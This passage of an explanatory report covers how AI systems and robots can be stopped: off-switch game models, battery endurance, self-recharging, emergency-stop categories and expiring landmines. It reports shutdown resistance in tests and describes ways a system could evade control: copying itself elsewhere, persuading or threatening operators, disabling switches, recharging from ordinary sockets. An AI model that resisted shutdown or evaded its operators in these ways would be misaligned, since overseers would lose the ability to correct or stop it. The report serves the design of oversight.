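0.7 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.3 × 20 × *e* = 7 − 13*e*.

This falls to 1 when *e* is 6/13, or about 0.46. Above that, the robot serves the human better by acting without asking.

An error rate of 0.46 is almost as bad as tossing a coin, so this robot would accept poor supervision. For a robot that was 99 percent sure the action was good, acting at once would be worth 9.7 and waiting would be worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so waiting would stop being better at an error rate of only 2 percent. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car knows what it should do and the toddler is a bad judge of when to stop it.

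The paper also considers a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. This human allows an action worth *U* with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where a higher β means worse judgment. With β = 10, the human would wrongly veto the good action 27 percent of the time but allow the bad one only 12 percent of the time. Waiting would still be worth about 4.4.

In this model, if a robot's logs mislead its operators so badly that they choose correctly only half the time, waiting is worth 0.5, and even a well-meaning robot would do better to ignore them. From the outside, it would look just like a rogue system. Operators therefore need information that the system can't change, such as readings from a separate electricity meter. Making the robot extremely unsure of itself wouldn't solve the problem, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that too much uncertainty makes it less useful,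 especially when it has many actions to choose from.

### Objections to the model

The robot's willingness to wait depends on its having a correct model of what humans might value. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot with a 10 percent chance of a programming error that makes it count a loss as a gain. In half of the cases where the error is present, the robot does something that makes the human lose 50 units of value, and it ignores the shutdown command because nothing the human could tell it would change its calculation. A 5 percent chance of losing 50 is an average loss of 2.5, and the human can never gain more than 2, so the human would be better off without the robot.

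Hard-wiring the robot to obey the shutdown command makes the game worth 0.9 to the human. A circuit breaker works in much the same way, so the example supports having a power switch instead of relying on the system to cooperate. But Carey then lets the robot avoid the place where the human can use the command, and the loss returns. A data-center system could similarly copy itself to another site before anyone gave the order.

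The original model also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which this isn't true. An assistant has code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which one the code was written for. Old code does little harm on the new system, but new code crashes a computer running the old system. The average result is worth 1 if the assistant always asks first, and 1.75 if it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code.

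Even a loyal assistant with a perfectly rational user may sometimes do better by not asking. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the human more information can sometimes make the assistant defer less. Better information alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a system will wait for its operators, though this is not a reason for them to know less.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that if the robot can learn what the human wants in some other way, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the incentive to wait can disappear if a system treats its goal as settled. Developers don't build today's leading models around an explicit estimate of what people value, so the game is more useful for designing AI than for predicting how existing models will behave.

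*The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that models from several companies have sometimes resisted being shut down in artificial tests, but that nobody knows how often they would do so in ordinary use. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that such results fall well short of showing that a system would resist an urgent request to stop before it caused a catastrophe. The request is evidence of danger, so a system that cares about people has a reason to obey. A system might also prefer to continue but still stop when told, as Thorstad's dog drops food it finds on a walk. This is a reasonable argument against assuming that every advanced system will resist. It is less reassuring about a system that doesn't care what people want, and the risk of such a system is the main reason to have a power switch.

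### Persuasion and dependence

A system doesn't have to disable a switch if it can persuade people not to use it. In the earlier example, suppose the human allows every good action but has probability *q* of being persuaded to allow the bad one. Waiting is then worth 7 − 6*q*. If the persuasion always works, this falls to 1, the same as having no veto, even though the switch still works.

The system might claim that an alarm was false, promise a valuable discovery if it could keep running, or threaten to reveal a secret. One defense is to give the decision to people who never talk to the system and who have their own evidence. Another is to agree beforehand on conditions that trigger an automatic shutdown, although this brings back the problem of false alarms.

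People may also want to keep the system running without being persuaded to. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) points out that human control requires people to recognize when they should shut a system down and then to do it, and that they may be tempted to keep enjoying its benefits. He explores giving an AI system the main goal of being shut down, with an off switch that it could reach only if it became dangerously capable. Until then, it would work on a secondary goal that people gave it. No human would have to decide at the critical moment, but people might have come to depend on the system by the time it reached the switch.

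Dependence makes any shutdown harder to justify. If the cost of stopping a model rises from $50 million to $2.5 billion because more businesses rely on it, the alarm in the earlier example has to be 50 percent likely to be real, instead of 1 percent, to justify a shutdown. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that institutions sharing the same models or infrastructure could fail together, and that handing over more decisions could gradually weaken people's ability to make their own. A hospital that has let AI plan its staffing for five years can't easily return to doing it by hand the same day. It could maintain the skill by switching the AI off for a few hours every month, which would also show managers what a longer outage would disrupt.

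### Abuse by governments and attackers

A switch that can stop a dangerous AI system can also stop a useful one. In the March 2026 attacks, Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain, disrupting their power, according to Fortune (2026). At the end of April, Amazon expected the recovery in the Emirates to take several more months, and its status page listed 37 services there as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). The attacks are a good reason not to publish a list of the breakers and gas valves that would stop each major data center, although the attackers didn't need an official kill switch and much of the delay came from physical damage.

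Governments could misuse a switch. In January 2011, Egypt's government ordered internet companies to disconnect most of the country during mass protests, and the shutdown lasted about five days. A government with similar power over AI could cut off a service that its opponents relied on, or shut down a foreign company's model to help a domestic competitor, and claim in either case that it was responding to an emergency. Barnett and Scher leave open which authority should control an international off switch and how to protect it from hackers or a misaligned AI system. Such a system might use the switch to shut off the AI that people were using to monitor it.

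Requiring several people to approve an order makes abuse harder but can also block a justified shutdown. Suppose three officials each independently approve 90 percent of justified orders and 10 percent of unjustified ones. If all three have to agree, only 0.1 percent of unjustified orders get through, but so do only 73 percent of justified ones. If any two are enough, the figures are 2.8 percent and 97 percent, both better than with a single official. The advantage shrinks if all three rely on the same falsified log or answer to the same politician.

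## How long robots and drones run without recharging

Robots and drones run on batteries, so opening a breaker doesn't stop one that is already moving. Its battery will run down without anyone intervening, usually in under an hour for a small quadcopter and in a few hours for a humanoid robot. This limit protects people only if the machine can't recharge and can't do serious harm before the battery is empty.

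### The endurance formula

A machine's endurance is how long it runs before it has to recharge, refuel or swap batteries. The calculation is the same as for a data center's backup batteries:

*t* = usable battery energy / average power.

A humanoid robot that has 2 kilowatt-hours of usable energy and draws 500 watts on average runs for 4 hours (2,000 watt-hours / 500 watts). Usable energy is a little less than the battery's nominal capacity because the electronics shut the robot down early to prevent the damage that draining the cells completely would cause.

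Dividing a battery's capacity by its run time gives the robot's average power draw. The American company Figure claims a capacity of 2.3 kilowatt-hours and a run time of five hours for its third-generation battery, according to Flaherty's *Structural battery boost for humanoid robot*, which implies an average of 460 watts. Tesla's second Optimus robot has the same capacity but lasts about two hours in motion, which implies about 1,150 watts. The two run times probably describe different amounts of work, so a run time is of little use unless the maker also says what the robot was doing.

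### What drains the battery

Walking uses a lot of energy. Engineers measure it by the cost of transport, the energy a walker uses divided by its weight and the distance it covers. The power needed for walking is then

*P* = cost of transport × mass × *g* × speed,

where *g* is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 meters per second squared. The survey *Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* (2025) puts the cost of transport above 0.7 for today's humanoids and at 0.2 for people. At 0.7, a 60-kilogram robot walking at 1 meter per second needs

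0.7 × 60 × 9.8 × 1 ≈ 412 watts.

Another 100 watts for computing and sensors brings the total close to the 500 watts in the example. If the robot walked as efficiently as a person, it would need only about 218 watts in all and could run for nine hours.

Wheels can help a robot run longer by reducing the power it uses to move. *X2-N* (2026) describes a 30.7-kilogram robot that can walk or roll. At 1 meter per second, it drew 173 watts walking and 111 watts rolling.

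Even standing still takes power, because the motors have to hold the joints in place. Yanagida, Miyazawa and Horii (2026), in *Stay Seated*, measured 111 watts for a standing Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid, and 101 watts for the same robot sitting on a chair. With its 421 watt-hour battery, the robot could stand for about 3.8 hours or sit for about 4.2. They extrapolated these times from a single one-minute trial in each posture, so the difference is uncertain.

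Heavy lifting can halve a robot's running time. Boston Dynamics (2026) lists a running time of four hours for its Atlas robot, or two hours with heavy lifting. The battery is the same, so heavy lifting must double the average power draw.

Cold reduces the energy a battery can supply. At −20 °C, the lowest temperature at which Boston Dynamics rates Atlas, a lithium-ion battery might supply a quarter less energy than at room temperature. The example robot would then run for three hours instead of four.

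Onboard computing shortens battery life most in small or slow robots. In *Offload or Overload*, Pohland, Foukas and colleagues (2026) studied Stretch 3, a wheeled household robot with a 216 watt-hour battery. Its motors and sensors average 30 watts. With a 6-watt computer that only relays data to a distant server, the robot draws 36 watts and runs for 6 hours. They found that larger onboard processors could drain the battery up to 160 percent faster, which works out to a total draw of about 94 watts and a running time of 2.3 hours. The most power-hungry of these processors would shorten the 500-watt humanoid's run by less than half an hour.

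Pauses can affect running time more than any of the factors above. *ToddlerBot* (2025), which describes a miniature humanoid, estimates that an hour of continuous walking would take 75 watt-hours, 60 for the motors and 15 for the computer and camera. In the laboratory, where the robot walked only occasionally, a charge lasted three to five hours.

### Why a bigger battery helps less and less

A machine has to carry its batteries, so each additional kilogram adds less running time than the one before. Suppose the example humanoid weighs 50 kilograms without its battery, and each kilogram of battery stores 200 watt-hours. With *b* kilograms of battery, it runs for

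*t* = 200*b* / (100 + 6.9 × (50 + *b*)) hours,

where 100 watts is the fixed load and 6.9 watts is the walking power for each kilogram. Ten kilograms of battery give 3.9 hours, 20 give 6.9 and 40 give 11.1. However large the battery became, the robot could never reach 29 hours (200/6.9). A real robot would do worse, because it would need stronger and heavier legs. Space runs out too, since the battery has to fit inside the torso, as Hawkins (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Batteries*, points out. Figure saves some weight by making the battery's casing part of the robot's structure.

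The penalty is greater for a hovering drone because, with the same rotors, the power needed to hover rises with weight to the power of 1.5. A quadcopter that weighs 1 kilogram without its battery might fly for 30 minutes on a half-kilogram battery. A 1-kilogram battery would extend the flight to 39 minutes and a 2-kilogram one to 42, but with a 3-kilogram battery the flight would last only 41 minutes.

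### Endurance by type of machine

Most published endurance figures come from manufacturers, who choose the test conditions.

| Machine | Endurance | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Full-size humanoid: Atlas | 4 hours; 2 with heavy lifting | Maker's claim, 2026 |
| Small humanoid: Unitree G1 | 3.8 hours standing | Power measured in a laboratory in 2026, time extrapolated |
| Humanoid in a factory: Digit | 4-hour shifts with a recharge between them | Reported from work |
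| Four-legged robot: Spot | About 90 minutes | Maker's claim |
| Wheeled warehouse robots | Roughly 8 to 14 hours | Makers' claims |
| Small quadcopter: DJI Mavic 4 Pro | 51 minutes | Maker's claim, 2025 |
| Battery-powered fixed-wing drone: Puma 3 AE | Up to about 3 hours | Maker's claim |
| Fuel-burning fixed-wing drone: MQ-9A | Up to 27 hours | Maker's claim |
| Underwater glider: Slocum | Up to 18 months; 221 days on an Atlantic crossing | Maker's claim; measured at sea in 2009 |
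| Solar aircraft: Zephyr | 67 days | Measured in flight, 2025 |

Underwater gliders last so long because they use only a watt or two of power on average. A glider pumps a little fluid to make itself sink or rise, and its wings turn the vertical movement into forward movement, so most of the time it doesn't run a propeller. However, it travels more slowly than a person walks.

Claimed running times for humanoids are rising quickly. In July 2026 the Chinese manufacturer UBTECH defended one of its robots by saying that full-size humanoids typically run for two to four hours (TechNode, *UBTECH says full-size humanoid robots typically run for only two to four*, 2026). In November it announced the Walker S3, which it says can work for up to eight hours on a charge (TechNode, *UBTech unveils Walker S3 humanoid with eight-hour battery life*, 2026). But *UBTech's Walker S3 Humanoid Works Eight-Hour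 Shifts and Swaps Batteries* (Faisal, 2026) describes eight-hour shifts on two batteries that swap in 30 seconds, so the robot may use several batteries per shift. Until somebody times the robot at work, two to four hours is the safer assumption for a full-size humanoid.

### Recharging without human help

Many robots already drive or walk to a charger by themselves. The Robot Report lists automatic docking among the features of Digit, a humanoid that the American company Agility Robotics sells to warehouses and factories. The next version, Digit 5, should work for 90 minutes after nine minutes of charging, according to *充电9分钟工作90分钟，人形机器人要忙起来了* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The previous model worked for two minutes per minute of charging. At the new ratio, a robot could work for almost 22 hours a day (24 × 90/99), and Agility promises more than 20. Customers won't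 begin trials until 2027.

Charging this fast requires special equipment. A robot that averages 500 watts would need a charger of at least 5 kilowatts to work ten minutes for each minute of charging. An ordinary American wall socket can supply about 1.4 kilowatts continuously, enough for the robot to work nearly three-quarters of the day. In 2009 the robotics company Willow Garage had its PR2 robot find ordinary sockets in an office and plug itself in. A robot with that skill and a portable charger could recharge in almost any building with power, so its owner couldn't stop it just by switching off the official charging station.

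Battery swapping nearly eliminates the pause for recharging. UBTECH says its Walker S2 was the first humanoid to swap its own batteries, which takes less than three minutes at a swap station. The robot carries two batteries and can run on one while it replaces the other. UBTECH advertises round-the-clock operation, but MERICS, a Berlin research institute that studies China, reports that UBTECH's work with large technology companies has been limited to pilots and concept tests. The company has demonstrated the swap, but not months of unattended work.

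Other companies have followed with robots that change their own batteries. Boston Dynamics says Atlas takes three minutes to swap its battery, and *Galbot’s S1 Robot Can Work for Up to 8 Hours* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that the S1 also changes its own. Samsung joined them in December 2026, according to *Samsung’s New Humanoid Robot Swaps Its Own Batteries To Work 24/7* (Ubergizmo, 2026).

A battery-swap station depends on whoever owns it and supplies its electricity, but cutting that supply may not stop the robots for days. An Atlas battery charges in 1.5 hours and lasts at least two, so one spare is enough to keep one robot working. If the station held ten charged spares when its power failed, the robot could do another 40 hours of ordinary work, at four hours per battery. To stop the robot sooner, someone would have to lock the rack or remove the batteries. The robot also needs a factory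 to make new batteries as the old ones wear out. Faisal reports that UBTECH rates each Walker S3 battery for 3,000 charges, which is less than three years at three a day.

### Cables, hydrogen, sunlight and food

A robot running on a cable has no battery limit, but anyone in the room can unplug it. In October 2026, Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, announced that a Figure 03 robot had walked on a treadmill for nine days, taking 1.2 million steps. The video shows a power cable attached to the robot, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Un robot humanoïde parcourt 1,2 million de pas lors d'un test d'endurance* (2026). The test is therefore evidence about how well the joints last, but not about the battery.

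Hydrogen lets a drone carry more energy for its weight. A kilogram of hydrogen contains about 33 kilowatt-hours, over 100 times as much as a kilogram of battery, although the tank and fuel cell offset much of this advantage. In 2013 the US Naval Research Laboratory kept its small Ion Tiger aircraft in the air for 48 hours on liquid hydrogen. The flight required a plant to produce and chill the fuel and a crew to fill the tank. Hydrogen is less widely available than electricity, so a supplier could stop such a drone by withholding the fuel.

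Solar-powered aircraft have made the longest flights. Zephyr, made by the Airbus subsidiary AALTO, weighs 75 kilograms and is launched by hand. It climbs to about 75,000 feet on solar power by day, then sinks at night on battery power but stays above 60,000 feet (DroneXL, 2024). It can stay up overnight because its batteries store an unusually large amount of energy for their weight, which Unmanned Systems Technology's *HAPS Aircraft Sets 67-Day Continuous Flight Record Powered by Amprius Batteries* (2025) attributes to their silicon anodes.

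On February 20, 2025, a solar-powered Zephyr aircraft took off from AALTO's base in Kenya. AALTO's *Zephyr sets world record for longest continuous flight* reports that it stayed up for 67 days, 6 hours and 52 minutes, and that the flight "concluded" on April 28. Aerospace America reports that the company had to ditch the aircraft in the Indian Ocean for reasons it was still investigating, its second such loss in three years. The company had hoped to reach 200 days. Sunlight removed the need to refuel, but the aircraft still depended on a launch crew, ground operators and several countries' permission to cross their airspace.

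Sunlight is much less useful to a walking robot. A square meter of panel in a sunny place yields about 1 kilowatt-hour a day. The 500-watt humanoid would need 12 square meters to work around the clock, far more than it could carry. With 1 square meter on its back, it could work two hours a day. It could also spread a larger panel on the ground and wait to recharge. Charging by either method is too slow for factory work but might suit a robot that only had to move occasionally.

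Some researchers have built robots that get energy from food. In the 2000s, engineers in Bristol, England, built EcoBot-II, which ran on bacteria that digested dead flies. Eight flies powered it for about 12 days, but it moved only a few centimeters at a time with long pauses, and people had to feed it. A humanoid would need far more energy. Dry plants contain about 5 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, so if the robot could turn a tenth of that into electricity, it would have to gather and process 24 kilograms a day. Nobody has built a humanoid that can do this, so robots that find their own food are a much more distant prospect than robots that find a wall socket to recharge from.

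### Power for the body and power for the mind

A power cut affects a robot very differently depending on whether the model that steers it runs on a computer inside the robot or on a server far away.

| What loses power | Model on a distant server | Model inside the robot |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's chargers | The robot stops when its battery is empty, but the model can steer another robot | The robot and the model both stop when the battery is empty |
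| The distant data center | The robot stops or falls back on simpler software, often within seconds | The robot continues until its battery is empty |

The second row assumes that the data center loses all its power, including its backup supply. The wireless network between the server and the robot is another weak point, and the factory owner can usually switch it off at once.

Pohland and colleagues' tests show why developers find both arrangements awkward. The models that a household robot needs for mapping, planning, moving around and handling objects together take up about 50 gigabytes of memory, too much for the smaller onboard computers they tried. In one test, a pair of robot arms had to pass a roll of tape between them and put it in a box. The arms succeeded in 80 percent of attempts with either a data-center chip or Nvidia's large onboard computer, Thor, but in only 30 percent with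 an older, slower onboard computer.

Distance caused problems too. When the model ran on a nearby workstation, the success rate fell from 80 to 70 percent after an average network delay of 10 milliseconds each way was added. With 20 attempts at each task, that is two fewer successes, which could be chance. The drop to 30 percent, or ten fewer successes, is much stronger evidence that slow responses interfere with delicate work. The arms' cameras also sent about 100 megabits of video a second, so a fleet of such robots could overload a factory's wireless network.

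If the connection fails completely, a remotely steered arm soon runs out of instructions. The model in this test sent movements in batches of 50, each of which would last 1.7 seconds at 30 movements a second. What a robot does after that depends on its designer. A humanoid usually keeps its balance with an onboard controller, so it could stand still or sit down after losing the remote model. A delivery robot might finish its route from a stored map.

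Running the model on board removes this weakness, and manufacturers are adding the hardware to do it. UBTECH lists the Walker S3's computing capacity as 2,070 trillion operations per second, the same figure Nvidia gives for Thor, so the robot may well use one. Without an outside connection, the robot could probably run a model like the one that steered the arms.

Robots still cannot run the largest models on board. Thor has 128 gigabytes of memory, while the 500-gigabyte example model needs a server that draws up to 10.2 kilowatts. Even if a humanoid could carry that server, running it at full power would drain the robot's 2-kilowatt-hour battery in about 12 minutes. For now, cutting power to a data center could therefore stop a robot from planning as well as a leading model while leaving it able to walk, grasp and follow a simpler plan. Power cuts may not keep this effect as smaller models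 improve.

Several robots may also depend on the same server. Pohland and colleagues found that one data-center chip could respond to four robots almost as quickly as if each had its own Thor. Stopping that chip would disable all four robots, whereas if one robot's battery ran out, the model could still use the other three.

Jamming the radio link to the pilot was once a good way to stop a military drone. In the war in Ukraine, both sides have responded with drones that unwind a thin optical fiber behind them, which carries video and commands but no power. Other drones can lock onto a target and fly the last part of the route by themselves. Neither kind needs a radio link at the end of the flight, so only a drained battery or a direct defense can stop it.

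### When a few hours is short enough

How well a short battery life limits a machine depends on how quickly the machine can do harm. A robot vacuum cleaner that ignores its owner for two hours is a nuisance, but a humanoid robot that grabs a factory worker can injure them in a second. A four-hour battery offers no protection against that, so the factory needs an emergency stop.

Short battery life is most useful against plans that take days or weeks. If an advanced AI system relied on humanoid robots to repair power plants and replace servers, people could lock the charging stations and remove the spare batteries. Robots with four-hour batteries would all stop within four hours, and after about two hours on average if they were at random points in their charge. This works only while people control the buildings where the robots charge, and it gets much harder if thousands of robots can use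 ordinary sockets.

Short endurance also helps searchers. If a humanoid walked out of a factory at 1 meter per second with four hours of energy, it could get at most 14.4 kilometers away before it had to recharge. The search area would be a circle of about 650 square kilometers, which is large but possible to search. Each recharge would let the robot travel up to another 14.4 kilometers.

An armed drone can strike well before its battery runs out, so limited battery life doesn't provide any oversight. A small attack drone might fly for 20 minutes at 60 kilometers an hour. If its target is 5 kilometers away, it arrives in five minutes with three-quarters of its energy left. A smaller battery would protect people farther away by shortening the drone's range, but the drone could still reach anyone within range in minutes. To prevent a mistaken attack, people have to stop it before launch or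 have a way to call the drone off in flight.

Landing can extend a drone's running time from minutes to days. Forces in Ukraine have landed drones beside roads, where they wait with their motors off until a vehicle approaches. A drone with 150 watt-hours left and a camera and radio that draw 5 watts could wait for nearly 30 hours and still have a little energy to attack. At the same 5 watts, the humanoid with the 2-kilowatt-hour battery could sit in a storeroom for more than two weeks. A machine that has stopped moving may therefore have plenty of energy left, and people shouldn't assume it is safe to approach.

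## Batteries and emergency stops as built-in limits

A robot stops when its battery runs out, but nobody chooses when that happens, and anyone with a charger can start it again. Designers can build in firmer limits by making a machine permanently stop working at a set time, or by giving an operator a way to stop it at any moment.

A limit is a control only if somebody sets or operates it. A cordless drill runs down after an hour of use, but this protects nobody, because whoever holds the drill can recharge it. A landmine with a sealed, single-use battery expires on a schedule its manufacturer chose. This works even if the mine is never found, but no one can bring the date forward. A factory robot's emergency stop button works within a second, provided someone notices the danger and can reach the button.

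### Landmines that expire

A landmine is a very simple autonomous weapon. It explodes when a person or vehicle comes near, without any further decision by the soldiers who laid it, and can do so decades after a war ends. In 1996 governments amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to limit how long some mines may stay active.

The *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1996) distinguishes self-destruction, in which a mechanism destroys the mine, from self-deactivation. It defines self-deactivation as automatically disabling a munition through the "irreversible exhaustion" of an essential part, such as its battery. An electronic mine can't fire once its battery is dead because its detonator needs current. Under the protocol's definition, a robot with a rechargeable battery does not self-deactivate when the battery runs flat, because recharging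 reverses the exhaustion.

The protocol's technical annex sets reliability limits for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter, and for hand-laid ones outside marked and guarded areas. No more than 10 percent may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup self-deactivation feature, so that no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the backup may fail in only 1 percent of the mines that didn't destroy themselves:

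0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001.

Of 100,000 mines, up to 10,000 could therefore still be intact after 30 days, and up to 100 could still be active after 120 days. The limits for anti-vehicle mines are looser. Scattered ones need such mechanisms only "to the extent feasible".

American forces used about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War, according to POGO's *Lessons Learned Using Landmines in War with Iraq*, a watchdog group's summary of a report by Congress's auditors. These mines predated the 1996 limits but worked on the same principle. The auditors' report, GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), describes their effect as unknown. A contractor clearing part of Kuwait reportedly found nearly 2,000 of them, about 1.7 percent of the total. The Department of Defense objected that a draft of the report confused landmines with other unexploded munitions and so implied too high a failure rate.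 American officials have also cited tests of tens of thousands of mines, none of which stayed active after its battery should have died. These tests are fairly good evidence that batteries expire as planned. The Kuwaiti count is weak evidence against this, because a mine can fail to destroy itself and still be unable to explode.

But a dead battery leaves the explosive in the ground. A deminer can't tell from the outside whether a mine has expired and has to treat every one as live. Heat might set off the explosive, and somebody could dig it up to make a bomb. UNODA's *CCW Amended Protocol II* therefore still requires the government controlling the territory to clear the mines after the fighting ends. It also forbids self-deactivating mines whose anti-handling devices, which explode when someone tampers with the mine, can still work after the mine deactivates. More than 150 countries have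 joined the 1997 treaty that bans all anti-personnel mines, including those that expire.

Similar rules could apply to an armed robot. A gun with its own battery should not be able to fire after the robot carrying it has expired, and somebody would still have to collect the ammunition. The part that expires would have to be hard to replace, such as a circuit built into the motor controller that permanently breaks after a certain date. This might suit an attack drone meant for a single mission, but a company that expects years of work from a warehouse robot is unlikely to accept a fixed expiry date.

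### Three ways to stop a machine

Emergency stops let people choose when a machine stops. The international standard IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories. The definitions below follow *Stop Categories*, by the Danish robot-arm maker Universal Robots.

| Category | What happens | Power to the motors afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The motors lose power at once | Off |
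| 1 | The motors bring the machine to a controlled stop, then lose power | Off |
| 2 | The motors bring the machine to a controlled stop | On |

A robot arm that moves at 2 meters per second and brakes at 10 meters per second squared stops in 0.2 seconds, after traveling 20 centimeters. With its power cut and no brakes, it could coast farther or drop its load. A category 1 stop, which brakes the arm before cutting power, is therefore often safer than a category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately. A category 2 stop leaves the motors powered, so a fault could set the machine moving again. It is suitable for a pause in the work, but according to *Stop Category*, a page by the sensor manufacturer wenglor, it may not be used for shutdown in the event of danger.

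All three categories concern the motors. Schneider Electric, which makes industrial controls, describes a category 0 stop as removing power from the "machine actuators", the parts that produce movement. The computer may stay on, so pressing the button could freeze a robot's arms while the AI model inside it kept computing and sending messages over the network. An emergency power-off in a data center, by contrast, cuts power to the computers. For a robot's stop button to stop the model too, the designer has to connect it to the computer and the radio.

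A category 1 stop depends partly on the program that slows the machine down. A timer outside that program's control can limit this dependence. If the timer cuts power to the motors half a second after someone presses the button, a faulty or hostile program can misuse that half second but can't extend it.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

An industrial arm bolted to the floor is usually safe when its power is cut, but a humanoid robot may fall on someone. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that the fall could be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. The engineering society IEEE (2025) points out in a report on humanoid standards that a robot may topple even with all its joints braked, because it can stand only by constantly correcting its balance.

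A rough calculation shows how hard it could hit. Suppose a robot 1.7 meters tall locks its joints and tips over like a uniform rod. Its head reaches the floor at

√(3 × *g* × height) = √(3 × 9.8 × 1.7) ≈ 7.1 meters per second,

or about 25 kilometers an hour. With limp joints it would crumple instead, which reduces its reach but could still trap someone under 60 kilograms of machinery.

IEEE suggests classifying robots by how they respond to an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power. The last column lists what each response depends on.

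| Level | Response | What has to work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All power goes off at once | The switch |
| 1 | Brakes absorb the robot's motion | The brakes |
| 2 | The robot curls up, whatever is around it | Motors, power and a fixed program |
| 3 | The robot examines its surroundings and moves to a safe position | Sensors, planning software, motors and power |
| 4 | The robot always moves so that a sudden collapse would not endanger people | Sensors and planning software, before anything goes wrong |

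The higher levels protect bystanders better from an ordinary fault but require more trust in the software. If an AI system has taken over the robot, it can ignore a command to find a safe place to sit down. A level 0 stop doesn't depend on the system's cooperation, but the robot falls. A separate safety controller can combine the two by giving the main software a few seconds to sit the robot down, then cutting the power regardless.

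A robot that loses its main battery also needs a little stored energy to sit down. IEEE treats this reserve as an extra feature of level 3. If sitting takes 2,000 watts for 3 seconds, the robot needs 6,000 joules, or 1.7 watt-hours. A humanoid that uses 500 watts to walk could walk for only 12 seconds on that reserve, so it would be able to stop safely without being able to get far.

The robot Digit shows how recently manufacturers began to solve this problem. According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the third generation at first had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added an external safety controller, but the robot fell if communication with it failed. A later version had an onboard safety controller and a category 1 stop, which also worked when the connection dropped. Even so, customers had to keep Digit behind barriers. In Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*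 (2025), Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, said that the industry didn't "even have the basic" red-button stop.

Agility unveiled Digit 5 in September 2026 as a robot that can work near people without barriers. It watches for them and moves aside, stops or sits down (Tangermann, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, 2026). Sitting down early is sensible because a seated robot can lose power without falling far. But the robot must first detect the person, and Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) notes that legged humanoids are still less predictable and riskier around people than similar robots on wheels.

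### Safety standards for balancing robots in 2026

No finished international safety standard deals specifically with balancing robots. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing one for industrial sites, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. In mid-2026 it was a committee draft, so experts were still commenting on it before the wider vote. Novanta, a company in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so publication is likely around mid-2028. The draft excludes household, military and flying robots, as well as those that a person steers continuously.

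One difficulty is how to measure safety. For important safety functions on industrial robots, existing rules generally require a reliability rating that allows between one dangerous failure per million hours and one per ten million. A fleet of 1,000 robots, each working 6,000 hours a year, could have between 0.6 and 6 such failures a year. IEEE considers this measure inadequate for balance, because a humanoid can fall without any part failing, for instance after a hard push. It recommends testing how often robots stay upright in particular tasks and conditions.

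R15.08-1, an American standard for industrial mobile robots, is the only existing safety standard IEEE found that doesn't exclude balancing robots. ANSI, the American standards institute, lists it as reaffirmed in 2026. The standard's stability rules cover only tipping caused by a load that is too heavy or too far from the base.

China is moving faster. A Chinese humanoid standard described by Robotics and Automation News (2026) calls for emergency stops and for robots to freeze or slowly lower their arms if they lose their control connection. A two-legged robot can freeze safely only if its motors keep balancing it, so freezing works like a category 2 stop and leaves the robot able to move again. In August the industry ministry proposed at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, including rules for unique identifiers, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards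 for humanoid robots* (2026). A later ethics draft calls for tamper-proof identifiers and a one-click switch, but according to Stan's *Humanoid robot ethics standard* (2026), the switch would turn off a robot's emotional features, not its power.

### When a drone loses its control link

Cutting a flying drone's power makes it fall, so designers usually program a gentler response for when the radio link fails. A consumer quadcopter typically flies back to its takeoff point, though its owner can often set it to hover or land instead. A larger fixed-wing drone can't hover, so it usually flies to a preset point and circles while its operators try to reconnect.

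Programmed responses to lost contact, such as returning to base, work only if the onboard software carries them out. In August 2010, the US Navy lost contact with a Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, over Maryland. A software fault kept it from returning to base as programmed, and it flew about 37 kilometers, into restricted airspace near Washington, before its operators regained control. A year earlier, American forces had shot down one of their own Reaper drones after losing control of it over Afghanistan. It was heading for the border and had too much fuel left for them to wait for it to run out.

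Lost-link rules also give outsiders some control, since anyone with a jammer can make many drones fly home or land. This helps the police near an airport. Armies see it as a weakness, so they have an incentive to build drones that continue the mission without a link.

### Permission that has to be renewed

A dead man's switch stops a machine unless someone keeps operating the switch. Train drivers have long had to hold down a handle or pedal, so that the brakes come on if the driver collapses. Many industrial robots have a handheld switch with three positions, and the robot moves only while the operator holds the switch in the middle position. It stops if the operator lets go or squeezes hard, because people who panic may do either.

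A robot working alone could use a digital version. Its owner's server would send a signed permission that expired after a few minutes, and a circuit separate from the AI computer would stop the motors if no new permission arrived. Each permission would need a new number so the robot couldn't reuse a recorded message. This is Nitzberg's idea of a regular message to data-center chips, applied to motors.

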